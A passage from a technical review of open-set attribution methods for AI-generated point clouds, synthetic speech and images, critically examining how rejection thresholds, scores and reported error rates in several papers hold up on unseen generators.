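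Results on the tuning generators also did not predict which encoder would perform better on new ones. For chairs, the two encoders had recalls of 0.99 and 1.00 on the tuning generators, PDGN and SetVAE. On the new generators, PointNet's recall was 0.81 and DGCNN's was 0.43. PointNet's lower $P$ may explain part of this gap.

*SoftFlow* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a point-cloud generator built by modifying PointFlow, one of the known sources. PointFlow tended to produce blurry clouds without thin structures such as chair legs and wing tips. Kim, Lee and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the noise that a normalising flow reshapes, which fills a volume, and the points of a thin structure, which lie almost on a line or a surface. They added random noise to the training points, told the network how much they had added, and set that amount to zero when generating. They kept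 the design of PointFlow's encoder and its way of modelling first the overall shape and then the points, but replaced its continuous flows with discrete ones.

FakePCD might therefore attribute SoftFlow's point clouds to PointFlow, much as Livne and colleagues found with fine-tunes of known image generators. However, SoftFlow and PointFlow share design but not trained weights, so they are less closely related than a fine-tune and its original model. SoftFlow's sharper wing tips might also make its airplanes resemble the real collection, since the PointNet encoder relies partly on wing tips to identify real airplanes.

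GPointNet is related to FakePCD's PointNet encoder because its own design derives from PointNet. *Generative PointNet* (2020) describes it as an energy-based model, a network that assigns each cloud a single number, the energy, and generates clouds by matching the statistical properties that this energy captures. A generator trained to match what a PointNet-like network measures might be especially hard for a PointNet encoder to recognise as new. The results don't clearly support this idea, because the PointNet encoder had the lower recall only for airplanes.

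Because the paper pools the two generators, its results don't show whether the system failed on both or mainly on one. Each generator supplied half of the clouds, however, so the pooled figures give a minimum for each. A pooled recall of 0.81 for chairs means that the PointNet version rejected at least 62 percent of the chairs from each generator, so SoftFlow's relationship to PointFlow did not prevent the encoder from rejecting most of its chairs. For airplanes, a pooled recall of 0.41 means that the same encoder accepted at least 18 percent of the airplanes from each generator, so the weakness on airplanes is not confined to SoftFlow.

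### Testing a threshold on sources it was not tuned for

Researchers working on rejecting unfamiliar inputs recognised the problem with this kind of tuning years before FakePCD. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) warns that the usual way of testing supervised detectors may overestimate how well they find outliers. Its proposed test uses the known data, one set of outliers to choose the threshold, and a different set to measure performance. It repeats this for the possible choices of outlier sets and averages the results, so that no single favourable pair determines the outcome.

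Humblot-Renaux and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that set a new threshold for each collection of outliers. A deployed system needs one threshold that works for any input. FakePCD's values of $P$ differ by shape, which is less of a problem because users can usually see whether a point cloud is a car or an airplane and apply the corresponding value, but they can't look up the right value for an unseen generator. Qu and colleagues advise users without examples of unseen sources to choose a $P$ between 70 and 95, the range of their best values. For airplanes, the curves cross inside that range, so users must still decide how to balance missed generators against false alarms.

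The second test of FakePCD follows the three-set design in one direction, with $P$ tuned on PDGN and SetVAE and recall measured on GPointNet and SoftFlow. Tuning $P$ on each of the four unseen generators alone and measuring recall on the other three would give 12 combinations for every shape and encoder. This would need no new training, because the encoder never learns from the unseen generators and only the threshold changes. Separate results for each combination would show whether a threshold tuned on one generator works for some of the others but fails on the rest.

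## Learned anchors for synthetic speech: the Proxy-Anchor system

Neamtu and colleagues' system identifies which text-to-speech system produced a recording by comparing the recording with one learned proxy per known source instead of stored examples. They tune their threshold on sources that are meant to be unseen and test on different ones. FakePCD's designers also tuned on unseen generators, but used the same ones in their main test.

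The recordings come from a public collection of entirely synthetic speech that Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) describe in *MLAAD*. Each model synthesizes 1,000 texts from audiobooks, speeches and interviews in each of its languages. The collection grew from 21 models in January 2024 to 119 in October 2025. Neamtu and colleagues use version 9, which contains 678 hours of speech from 140 systems in 51 languages.

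### From a recording to a similarity

The system processes a recording in four steps.

1. Wav2Vec2-BERT, a network pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech, converts the recording into features. The system takes them from the fourth of 24 layers, because early layers had worked better for detecting deepfakes, and averages them over time to get a list $a$ of 1,024 numbers.
2. A linear layer multiplies $a$ by a matrix and scales the result to length one. This gives the embedding $f(x)$, also with 1,024 numbers.
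3. The system computes the cosine similarity between the embedding and the proxy $p_k$ of each known source, $s_k=f(x)\cdot p_k$.
4. It turns the similarities into a rejection score and answers either "unknown" or the source with the most similar proxy.

Wav2Vec2-BERT stays frozen, so training changes only the matrix and the proxies, about 1.2 million parameters for 120 sources. The linear layer can stretch the directions in which speech systems differ and shrink those in which only voices or texts differ, but it cannot extract information that the features lack.

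### Margin and scale

The training loss comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning*. Let $P$ be the set of all proxies and $P^+$ the proxies whose sources appear in the current batch. For each proxy $p$, let $X_p^+$ be the recordings from its own source and $X_p^-$ the other recordings in the batch. With $s(x,p)$ the cosine similarity, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1{|P^+|}\sum_{p\in P^+}\log\Big(1+\sum_{x\in X_p^+}e^{-\alpha(s(x,p)-\delta)}\Big)+\frac1{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\Big(1+\sum_{x\in X_p^-}e^{\alpha(s(x,p)+\delta)}\Big).$$

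The first part pulls recordings toward their own proxy, and the second pushes them away from the others. The margin $\delta$ sets the similarities at which these forces weaken. If a recording is the only one from its source in the batch, the pull drops to half strength when the similarity reaches $\delta$. The push on a lone recording from another source drops to half strength when the similarity falls to $-\delta$. Neamtu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1, so training is meant to produce similarities above 0.1 with the right proxy and below −0.1 with the wrong ones.

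The scale $\alpha$ determines how strongly training concentrates on the recordings least similar to their own proxy. If two recordings have similarities of 0 and 0.2 with their own proxy, the loss pulls the first toward it 1.2 times as strongly as the second when $\alpha=1$, and about 600 times as strongly when $\alpha=32$, the value Neamtu and colleagues use. The older Proxy-NCA loss, which is related to the loss in the Drexel system, pulls every recording toward its own proxy equally.

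With these settings, the loss exerts almost no pull on a lone recording once its similarity to the proxy reaches 0.3, when the two are still 73 degrees apart. Neamtu and colleagues credit the loss with producing tight clusters, but much looser clusters would also satisfy the formula. Any greater tightness must come from the features or from the push of the loss's second part.

### Three rejection scores

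The system first applies softmax to the similarities, which gives a probability $\sigma_k$ for each known source. The three scores are

$$\text{softmax energy}=-\log\sum_k e^{\sigma_k},\qquad \text{entropy}=-\sum_k\sigma_k\log\sigma_k,\qquad \text{proxy distance}=1-\max_k s_k .$$

A higher score means the recording is more likely to come from an unseen source. The table applies the formulas to three invented recordings and four known sources.

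| Recording | Similarities | Softmax energy | Entropy | Proxy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | −1.643 | 1.292 | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −1.638 | 1.356 | 0.50 |
| Far from every proxy | 0.4, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.643 | 1.292 | 0.60 |

All three scores are higher for the ambiguous recording than for the confident one. The last recording has the same differences between similarities as the confident one, so softmax gives both the same probabilities. Only the proxy distance shows that the last recording is far from every proxy.

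The probabilities are also surprisingly even. The confident recording gets only 45 percent for its best match, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and softmax needs larger differences to favour one source strongly. With 120 known sources, the highest probability could not exceed 6 percent. Neamtu and colleagues attribute the good results of entropy to "sharply peaked" probabilities for known recordings. That can be right only if the software first multiplies the similarities by a factor that the published formulas do not include. With a factor of 32, as in the loss, the entropy would be almost 0 for the confident recording and 0.69 for the ambiguous one.

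Klein, Tak and Khoury (2025) introduced softmax energy in *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*. They had trained a network to identify 24 speech systems by cosine similarity and tried to reject other systems with ordinary energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of recordings from known systems, the network also accepted 92.3 percent of those from unseen systems. Using the highest softmax probability instead reduced this to 14.0 percent.

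Energy failed because an unseen recording often resembles many sources a little. For example, a known recording might have a similarity of 0.8 with one source and 0 with the other 23, while an unseen one has 0.5 with one source, 0.2 with nine and 0 with fourteen. The exponentials of these similarities add up to 25.2 for the known recording and 26.6 for the unseen one, so the unseen one looks more familiar. Applying softmax first corrects the order, because the many small similarities reduce each other's probabilities. With this change, the network accepted 10.9 percent of unseen recordings.

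The two invented recordings then score −3.21977 and −3.21974, which differ only in the fifth decimal place. When Klein and colleagues added the score to their training loss, they had to give it a weight of 200 million. The score's advantage over the highest softmax probability can also be very small. Khan, Uddin and Malik (2026), in *Dual-Branch Gated Fusion for Open-Set Audio Deepfake Source Tracing*, measured 10.4 percent with softmax energy and 10.5 percent with the highest probability.

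### A threshold from ten held-out systems

Neamtu and colleagues keep 20 speech systems out of training. They score recordings from ten of them and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of these scores, so that 95 percent lie above it. They then test on recordings from the other ten systems and on held-back recordings from known sources. Their "false positive rate" is the share of known recordings that the system wrongly rejects, called false rejection below.

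This method fixes recall and leaves the acceptance of known files open, the reverse of a threshold based on known sources. It lets the designer see where the output of real unseen systems falls and notice any overlap with known sources before deployment. But it requires setting aside ten systems that could otherwise have been known sources, which a platform with samples from only four generators could not do.

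The 95 percent recall is also less certain than the number of recordings suggests, because it is supposed to hold for new systems and the calibration set contains only ten systems. If the next system is exchangeable with those ten, there is a one in eleven chance that recall on it will be lower than on any of them, and it could be lower by any amount. The recordings from the ten systems are also pooled, so if each system supplies the same number, the threshold could miss half of one system's recordings and still reach 95 percent overall.

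Neamtu and colleagues write that minimising false alarms is paramount in forensic work. This supports setting the threshold on known recordings, which would control false rejection directly. The ten calibration systems could then be used to measure recall instead of to set the threshold.

### What the two experiments found

In the first experiment, Neamtu and colleagues treat each of the 140 systems as a separate source, which leaves 120 known sources. In the second, they manually merge versions of the same system, such as Llasa-1B and Llasa-3B, and have 110 known sources. The recall figures in the table are calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores, with unseen recordings as the positive class; the paper does not list them.

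| Known sources | Score | AUROC | False rejection | Recall on the ten test systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Softmax energy | 98.32% | 10.74% | 96.4% |
| 120 | Entropy | 97.98% | 9.59% | 93.7% |
| 120 | Proxy distance | 98.54% | 11.29% | 97.1% |
| 110 | Softmax energy | 99.14% | 3.15% | 93.6% |
| 110 | Entropy | 99.08% | 3.53% | 94.2% |
| 110 | Proxy distance | 99.35% | 2.04% | 91.2% |

The calibrated thresholds transferred fairly well, with recall staying within four points of the target. FakePCD's recall fell much further on generators it had not been tuned on.

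Neamtu and colleagues select the score with the lowest false rejection on the test data, which is entropy in the first experiment and proxy distance in the second. But each also has the lowest recall in its experiment. Entropy rejects fewer known recordings than proxy distance in the first experiment partly because its threshold was more lenient for all recordings. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, proxy distance is the best score in both experiments.

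The system identified the right source for 98.23 percent of recordings from known sources in the first experiment and 99.76 percent in the second, not counting rejections as errors. When rejections are counted as errors, known-source accuracy is between 88.6 and 90.4 percent with 120 sources and about 98 percent with 110.

Neamtu and colleagues consider the false alarm rates low enough for practical use. Judging from the published figures, the tests used between one and two recordings from known generators for every recording from an unseen one. If that ratio were 100 to 1, about nine in ten "unknown" answers would be wrong at the first experiment's error rates, and about seven in ten at the second's.

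### What the learned projection adds

Two simpler methods used the same Wav2Vec2-BERT features without the learned proxies.

| Method | Accuracy, 120 sources | Accuracy, 110 sources | False rejection, 120 sources | False rejection, 110 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-Anchor | 98.23% | 99.76% | 9.59% | 2.04% |
| Logistic regression | 98.16% | 99.59% | 13.73% | 16.51% |
| 21 nearest neighbours | 92.58% | 95.15% | 54.63% | 66.90% |

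Logistic regression, a linear classifier, identifies known sources almost as well as the Proxy-Anchor system, so the frozen features already separate those sources. The learned projection mainly improves rejection. The choice of score does not explain this advantage, because the Proxy-Anchor system's false rejection rate in the second experiment is still only 3.53 percent when it uses entropy, as logistic regression did.

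The result for nearest neighbours is harder to understand, because *TADA* (Stan, Combei and colleagues, 2025) had reported good results with this method. The two papers broadly agree on naming but disagree on rejection. *TADA* also used the average features from layer 4 of the same network and found the 21 nearest stored recordings, with no training. On 243 systems from five collections, it achieved an F1 score of 0.93 for naming and 0.84 for rejection.

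Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Stan and colleagues found little confusion between systems from different collections, so pooling five collections makes the task easier. For the unseen MLAAD systems alone, the rejection score was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three random draws. Each draw tested only two MLAAD systems.

The threshold matters just as much, because distances that separate known and unseen systems only moderately can give tolerable results at one threshold and very poor results at another. Stan and colleagues set theirs where the two kinds of error were equally common in the validation data, while Neamtu and colleagues required 95 percent recall. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 82.11 percent in the first experiment. If known and unseen scores followed two bell curves of equal width, this would mean error rates of about 26 percent at the balanced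 threshold and about 63 percent false rejection at 95 percent recall. The latter is somewhat more than the 54.63 percent that Neamtu and colleagues measured.

The number of neighbours may also have contributed. On MLAAD, Stan and colleagues got a better rejection score with a single neighbour (0.78) than with 21. Neamtu and colleagues tried only 21. They also used a later version of MLAAD, and cosine distance instead of Euclidean.

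Distance to stored examples also did poorly in a different setting. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Codec Source Tracing*, trained a classifier to identify neural codecs, the components that many speech generators use to produce sound. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known recordings, a nearest-neighbour rule accepted 17.75 percent of unseen ones on average, while a rule based on the highest softmax probability accepted 9.72 percent. They trained the network with cross-entropy, which doesn't optimise distances between embeddings, so the result fits the view that distance rules need an embedding trained for them.

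### What merging versions changes

Merging versions of the same system reduced naming errors from 1.77 to 0.24 percent, so most of the errors in the first experiment were probably between such versions. Klein and colleagues had seen the same pattern with the speech model Bark and its smaller version, which were mistaken for each other about 40 percent of the time.

Merging makes attribution less specific, so an investigator can learn that a recording came from Llasa but not which version produced it. In *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models for audio deepfake model attribution*, Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026) measured how much easier it is to identify an architecture than an exact checkpoint, or saved state of the weights. They collected ten checkpoints from each of four speech architectures and used nearest neighbours on the same layer-4 features. The F1 score was 0.98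 for the architecture but only 0.45 for the checkpoint.

Neamtu and colleagues describe their 130 merged sources as architectures, but many of these sources must still share an architecture. Müller and colleagues count 58 architectures among the 119 models of version 8. If the collection only grew, the 21 further systems in version 9 could raise this count to 79 at most.

Merging also changes the rejection test. Without it, Llasa-1B could be a known source and Llasa-3B an unseen one, so attributing a Llasa-3B recording to Llasa-1B would be an error. After merging, the two versions are either both known or both unseen. The second experiment therefore excludes some of the unseen sources that are hardest to reject, which could explain why false rejection fell from 9.59 to 2.04 percent.

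But an easier test should have helped the simpler methods too, and their false rejection rates rose. The choice of held-out systems may have mattered more than the merging. The paper does not specify whether both experiments held out the same systems, and it does not give results for individual systems or repeat the experiments with different held-out systems. Each of the ten test systems contributes about a tenth of the result, so the 8.8 percent of unseen recordings that the second experiment missed could be spread evenly across the systems or come almost entirely from one.

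Holding out the same systems in both experiments, and repeating this over several draws, would isolate the effect of merging. Another option is to hold out systems by date, as *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) does. It also merges related generators into families, but treats the systems that MLAAD added between versions 7 and 8 as unseen. This is closer to what a platform faces, since the generators it hasn't seen are mostly new.

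### A comparison between two different rates

To compare their system with earlier work, Neamtu and colleagues also tested it on the official split of MLAAD version 5, which has 24 known systems for training and 43 unseen ones in the test set. The false positive rates they compare measure different errors. Their 3.36 percent is the share of known recordings that their system rejects, while the 8.30 percent for the best system of Klein and colleagues is the share of unseen recordings that it accepts. Neamtu and colleagues call the difference a 60 percent reduction. Klein and colleagues also give every generator equal weight.

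Neamtu and colleagues report an "OOD accuracy" of 89.20 percent, but the paper does not specify whether this is recall on unseen systems. If it is, a fairer comparison is possible. Their system would reject 3.4 percent of known recordings and accept 10.8 percent of unseen ones, while the system of Klein and colleagues rejects 5 percent of known recordings and accepts 8.3 percent of unseen ones, so neither is clearly better.

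The paper also points out that 89.20 percent is almost twice the 44.82 percent reported in *Unveiling Audio Deepfake Origins* (Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues, 2025). That comparison is weak, because Kulkarni's system had an equal error rate of 55 percent on unseen systems, which is worse than guessing. The advantage in naming known sources is more convincing, at 98.57 percent against 95.80 for Klein and colleagues and 95.61 for Kulkarni and colleagues.

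Khan and colleagues also mix up two error rates. They report that the share of unseen recordings accepted fell by 83.5 percent from a baseline of 63.0 percent, but Klein and colleagues give that 63 percent as the baseline's equal error rate.

### Familiar voices and unfamiliar recordings

A speech system can also be recognisable by its voice. Some models in MLAAD were trained on a single speaker's recordings, such as those of the woman who recorded LJSpeech. *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) warns that if each generator has its own voice, a network may learn to tell the speakers apart instead of the generators.

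Klein and colleagues found that unseen systems were much harder to reject when they shared a training speaker with a known system. Six of their 43 unseen systems were trained on the same single speaker as a known system. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of recordings from known systems, their best network accepted 48.5 percent of recordings from these six but only 1.7 percent from the others. Neither more varied training data nor training on additional unseen systems noticeably improved the result for the six.

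Neamtu and colleagues do not report such a breakdown. Their main experiments divide each known system's recordings at random between training and testing, so the known test recordings have familiar languages and mostly familiar voices. An attribution model that partly recognised voices would lose little accuracy on them. The features contain more than the voice, since Pîrlogeanu and colleagues trained all four architectures on LJSpeech and could still distinguish them almost perfectly. Holding out some of MLAAD's LJSpeech systems and keeping others as known sources would test whether the Proxy-Anchor threshold can reject a new system with a familiar voice.

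Language can also indicate that a recording comes from an unseen system. In *Synthetic Speech Source Tracing using Metric Learning*, Koutsianos, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2025) counted 17,700 recordings from unseen systems in the version 5 test, 12,900 of them in languages absent from training. Rejecting every recording in those languages would catch 73 percent of the recordings from unseen systems. But it would also reject 46 percent of the recordings from known systems, so language alone cannot explain a false rejection rate of 3.36 percent.

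Neamtu and colleagues leave recordings from everyday conditions and deliberate attacks to future work. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues' results on the same features suggest that even ordinary changes to a known system can cause attribution errors. When they replaced the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, with one from another system, the F1 score for identifying the architecture fell from 0.98 to 0.55. The score was about 0.65 after they fine-tuned the speech models on a new speaker, as some voice-cloning services do. These tests had no "unknown" option, so they do not show whether a threshold would have rejected the altered recordings.

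MLAAD also contains no real speech. Xie and colleagues included real speech as a known source, and their best network recognised it almost perfectly when it came from the same collections as the training data. On real speech from three other collections, the F1 scores were 17, 77 and 5 percent. A platform using the Proxy-Anchor system would need a separate detector to remove real recordings first, and any it missed would go to a system that was not trained or tested on real speech.

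## A fixed 95 percent threshold tested on 27 image generators

A designer who has no unseen generators to tune on can still set a threshold that accepts 95 percent of files from known ones. Livne and colleagues tested this rule on images and reported how many images from each unseen generator it rejected. Their system, Raw-Patch Attribution (August 2026), stores no anchors or reference points. It rejects images when an ordinary classifier's confidence is too low, so the threshold is the 5th percentile of confidence instead of the 95th percentile of distance.

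### Averaging over patches

The network has only three convolutional layers and 5.9 million parameters. It computes one output per known generator for each 64-pixel patch, and the system averages these outputs over the whole image. On DRAGON, a collection of 25 generators, accuracy is 91.9 percent with one patch per image, 98.2 percent with 16 and 98.9 percent with all patches. Slightly larger patches are easier to classify individually, so small patches help mainly by giving the system more outputs to average.

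In DRAGON, every generator received the same captions and ran at its default settings. The second collection, OpenFake, is closer to what a platform would receive, with images from 27 open and commercial generators, varied prompts and resolutions, and unknown settings. The network identified the right generator for 95.0 percent of the OpenFake images. The best of four earlier methods reached 62.0 percent on DRAGON and 57.3 percent on OpenFake. In both collections, about 85 percent of the network's errors were confusions between models of the same family or between the closely related versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion.

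### Seventeen known generators and ten unseen ones

For the open-set test, Livne and colleagues drew 17 of the 27 OpenFake generators at random as known sources and treated the other ten as unseen. They did this five times, training a new network each time. When classification was limited to the 17 known sources, the networks averaged 95.8 percent accuracy.

The training used label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. With a smoothing of 0.2 and 17 sources, the usual formula sets the target at about 81 percent for the right generator and 1.2 percent for each of the others, so training penalises any probability above 81 percent. Livne and colleagues expect this to widen the gap in confidence between known and unseen images, but they don't report results without label smoothing for comparison.

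The paper's main text calls the score the "top-class margin", which normally means the gap between the two highest outputs or probabilities, but the supplement calls it the maximum softmax probability. Suppose one image gets 50 percent for one known generator and 45 percent for another, while a second image gets 40 percent for one generator and under 4 percent for each of the rest. The first image has the higher maximum but the smaller margin. The choice could matter for a new fine-tune that resembles two known relatives equally, because a margin would reject it more readily. The rejection rates for individual generators appear in the supplement, so they presumably use the maximum probability.

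The paper describes no separate calibration set. The threshold was apparently set on the same known images used to measure acceptance, in which case the 95 percent acceptance rate holds by construction. This probably makes little difference, because 17 generators with 400 test images each supply 6,800 scores, and a percentile of that many independent scores is stable to within about half a point. The paper also applies one threshold to all 17 generators without reporting acceptance for each, which is a bigger gap in the results. Some known generators may have far more than 5 percent of their images rejected.

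Averaged over the five draws, AUROC was 0.896 and the area under the OSCR curve was 0.875. The difference of about 0.02 is the chance that a known image receives higher confidence than an unseen one but is attributed to the wrong generator. Most of the OSCR area's shortfall from 1 therefore comes from unseen images that received higher confidence than known ones. Livne and colleagues compare their best draw, at 0.918, with the 0.913 that Nguyen and colleagues reported for their filter-based method. The five-draw average would be a fairer comparison, and the two tests also used different generators.

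At the 95 percent threshold, the system rejected about 52 percent of images from unseen generators. This figure is the average of the published rates for individual generators, weighted by how often each one was among the unseen. It is consistent with the system's AUROC of 0.896. If the scores of images from known and unseen generators followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply a rejection rate of about 55 percent for unseen generators at this threshold.

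### Which generators the threshold caught

The averaged values range from 3 to 99 percent. The table's second column shows the number of draws in which each generator was unseen, with members' counts added together for groups.

| Unseen generator | Times unseen | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 2 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1 | 96% |
| DreamShaper (Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tune) | 1 | 88% |
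| Ideogram 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 2 | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3 | 82% |
| GPT Image 1 | 2 | 77% |
| Midjourney 7 | 2 | 69% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 67% |
| Imagen 3 | 2 | 64% |
| Seven other models of the Flux family | 17 | 46–55% |
| SDXL | 3 | 41% |
| Four SDXL fine-tunes | 6 | 8–37% |
| Grok 2 | 3 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 2 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 1 | 3% |

The SDXL and Flux rows show that a threshold tends to miss an unseen generator when a related model is a known source. RealVis, an SDXL fine-tune, was a known source in four of the five draws. When another SDXL model was unseen, the network had usually learned to associate the family's fine detail with a known member, and it confidently attributed the image to that member. The Drexel system's trouble with StyleGAN may be another example.

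Livne and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of each generator's images and arranged the averages in a tree by similarity, without specifying which models were related. The tree helps explain the differences within the Flux family. HiDream, which reuses Flux's autoencoder (the component that compresses images and decodes them again), fell on the same branch as the Flux models, and the threshold rejected 55 percent of its images. Flux 1.1 Pro fell outside that branch, and the threshold rejected 84 percent of its images. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new architecture and autoencoder, sat apart from earlier Stable Diffusion models in the tree and was among the easiest generators to reject.

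However, family membership alone does not predict the result. The fine-tune epiCDream was a known source in every draw, yet the threshold rejected 82 percent of images from its base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 88 percent from DreamShaper, another fine-tune of that model. Chen and colleagues found that light fine-tunes keep the base model's fingerprint while strongly stylised ones lose it. This could explain the contrast with SDXL, but nobody has measured how far these fine-tunes depart from their base models.

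The two Midjourney versions differ even more. The threshold rejected only 3 percent of Midjourney 6's images in the one draw where that version was unseen and Midjourney 7 was known. It rejected 69 percent of Midjourney 7's images in the two draws where that version was unseen, although Midjourney 6 must have been known in both. Apparently, an unseen generator's images can be mistaken for those of a related generator without the reverse being true. This is possibly because version 7's images vary more and surround those of version 6 in the embedding, but a single draw for version 6 is weak evidence.

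### DALL·E 3 and Grok 2

Two of the worst results, for DALL·E 3 and Grok 2, can't be explained this way, because neither has relatives among the 27 generators, at least in the paper's grouping. The threshold rejected only 3 percent of DALL·E 3 images and 13 percent of Grok 2 images. DALL·E 3 was unseen in two draws and Grok 2 in three, so one unlucky choice of known sources can't account for the low rates. Livne and colleagues report that the network assigned these images to known generators with high confidence, but they don't report which ones.

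The score is the most likely cause. Softmax only compares the known sources with one another, so a DALL·E 3 image can get high confidence without closely resembling any of them, as unseen point clouds probably did with FakePCD's supervised classifier. Label smoothing doesn't prevent this because it limits confidence only on the training images.

Some evidence suggests that the embedding could do better. In one draw, Livne and colleagues sorted the images of the ten unseen generators by their embeddings, and DALL·E 3's images formed a clear group. They left out the known sources, so DALL·E 3 may still lie close to one of them. Scoring the same embeddings by their distance to the nearest known source would show whether it does, without any new training. If DALL·E 3's images lie far from all 17 sources, the confidence score is at fault, and if they lie close to one, the encoder is.

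### What an accepted name is worth

A user who receives a name needs to know how often the image really came from an unseen generator. The paper does not calculate this, but it follows from the two rates above and one further quantity, the share $\pi$ of incoming images that come from unseen generators. With $a$ the known-source acceptance and $r$ the unknown-source recall,

$$\text{share of accepted images from unseen generators}=\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)a}.$$

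The table applies this arithmetic with $a=0.95$ and $r=0.52$.

| Incoming images from unseen generators | Accepted images from unseen generators | "Unknown" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10% |

If half of the incoming images come from unseen generators, about a third of the names assigned are certain to be wrong. If a tenth do, the figure is about 5 percent. In that case, confusion among the known generators adds at most 4 percent, so the two kinds of error matter about equally. As images from unseen generators become rarer, the names become more reliable and the "unknown" answers become less reliable.

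The result also depends on which generators are new. The threshold rejected on average 22 percent of images from the four SDXL fine-tunes. If half of the incoming images came from fine-tunes like these, the fine-tunes would account for 45 percent of the accepted images, compared with 1 percent for generators as distinctive as Imagen 4. The fine-tune case is closer to what a model-sharing site would face. According to Livne and colleagues, such sites already host hundreds of thousands of models, most of them variants of at most a few hundred base models.

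### Compressed and resized images

These rejection rates apply to images as OpenFake collected them. To test robustness, Livne and colleagues trained a separate network on all 25 DRAGON generators, using clean images together with compressed, blurred and resized copies. Accuracy on clean images was only slightly lower, at 98.0 percent instead of 98.9. It declined gradually as the alterations got stronger, and heavy blur reduced it most. The network also handled cropping, which was not included in its training.

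Training on the altered copies changed what the network relies on. When the researchers filtered out the finer half of the detail in the test images, the original network was right only 13.8 percent of the time and the new one 83.3 percent. Generators therefore leave usable traces in coarser texture too, and a network learns to use them when its training images lack the finest detail.

This test had no unseen generators and no threshold, so it does not show how well a threshold set on clean images would work on compressed ones. Livne and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion. They also couldn't determine how much of a fingerprint comes from a model's weights and how much from settings such as the number of sampling steps, so a known generator run at unusual settings might look like a new one.

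### Imitating unseen generators during training

The networks described so far learned only to separate known sources from one another. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried to teach a network the boundary between known and unseen sources. Their method, POSE, uses altered copies of known images as stand-ins for images from unseen generators. It makes the copies with tiny networks, each with two convolutional layers. These networks learn to reproduce known images almost exactly, but their small errors change the fingerprint.

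Such imitations help only if they lie close to the known sources and differ from one another. Distant ones are too easy to recognise, and identical ones add nothing to training beyond the first. POSE therefore adds one tiny network per training round, whose loss keeps its images near the originals but pushes them away from those of an earlier tiny network. The main network learns to separate the altered images from each generator's real outputs.

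Yang and colleagues reduced all images to 128 pixels and tested POSE on 15 known classes, one of them real images, and 53 unseen models. Most of the models were GANs. The figures below are AUROC, averaged over five data splits.

| Unseen models that differ from a known one in | Same network without imitations | POSE |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 0.620 | 0.682 |
| Architecture | 0.760 | 0.842 |
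| Training images | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| All unseen models | 0.738 | 0.828 |

The area under the OSCR curve rose from 0.710 to 0.805. The gain was smallest on the hardest cases, models that repeat a known model's training with a different random seed. An older method that extracts noise patterns, as in camera forensics, scored 0.692 on these models without using any imitations, although it named only 55 percent of the known images correctly. The gains also may not carry over to newer generators, since POSE did much worse than the Drexel system in the 2025 test by Nguyen and colleagues.

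### Unlabelled images from the web

Actual images from new generators might work better than imitations, and platforms constantly receive them, though without labels. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (Thieu, Zhang and Bai, 2026) uses such images for a narrower task, deciding whether an image came from DALL·E 3 or from anything else. A company has the same task when it wants to recognise its own model's output.

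They begin with a linear classifier on CLIP features, trained on 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three other generators. They then add unlabelled images and treat every one of them as "not DALL·E 3", even though some may be. Taken alone, this would teach the classifier to answer "not DALL·E 3" to everything, so they constrain it. With $f$ the classifier, $L$ its loss, $\tilde x_i$ the $m$ unlabelled images and $x_j$ the $n$ labelled images with labels $y_j$, they solve

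$$\min_f\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f(\tilde x_i),\,\text{not DALL·E 3}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L\big(f(x_j),\,y_j\big)\le\alpha .$$

They set $\alpha$ at twice the original classifier's loss on the labelled images. This allows the classifier to become somewhat worse on images from known sources so that it can push as many unlabelled images as possible to the other side of its boundary.

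Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL were the hardest to distinguish from DALL·E 3. Average AUROC on these three rose from 0.904 to 0.927, with the largest gain for SDXL, from 0.862 to 0.903. Average AUROC stayed above 0.98 on the three generators with labelled images. A common alternative, in which the classifier labels the images it is confident about and retrains on them, reached 0.922 on the hard generators.

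However, the unlabelled collection included 67 images from each of the three hard generators. The gain therefore shows what a platform can achieve after a new generator's images have begun to arrive, whereas an open-set system needs to reject them from the start. Thieu and colleagues also set no threshold, so there is no acceptance or recall to compare with the other systems. For a classifier in use, they cite OpenAI's report on its DALL·E 3 detector, which wrongly flagged about 5 to 10 percent of images from other AI models.

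### Density in place of confidence

Giusti and colleagues leave the training alone and replace the score. Their system, Proto-LeakNet, passes an image through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and makes three versions of the result with different small amounts of noise. A network turns each version into an embedding, and an attention module decides how much weight each gets in the final one. To decide whether an image is from a known source, the system estimates how densely the embeddings of known images fill the space around it. With $h_1,\dots,h_N$ the known embeddings and $D$ their number of dimensions, the density at $h$ is

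$$p(h)=\frac1{N(2\pi\sigma^2)^{D/2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

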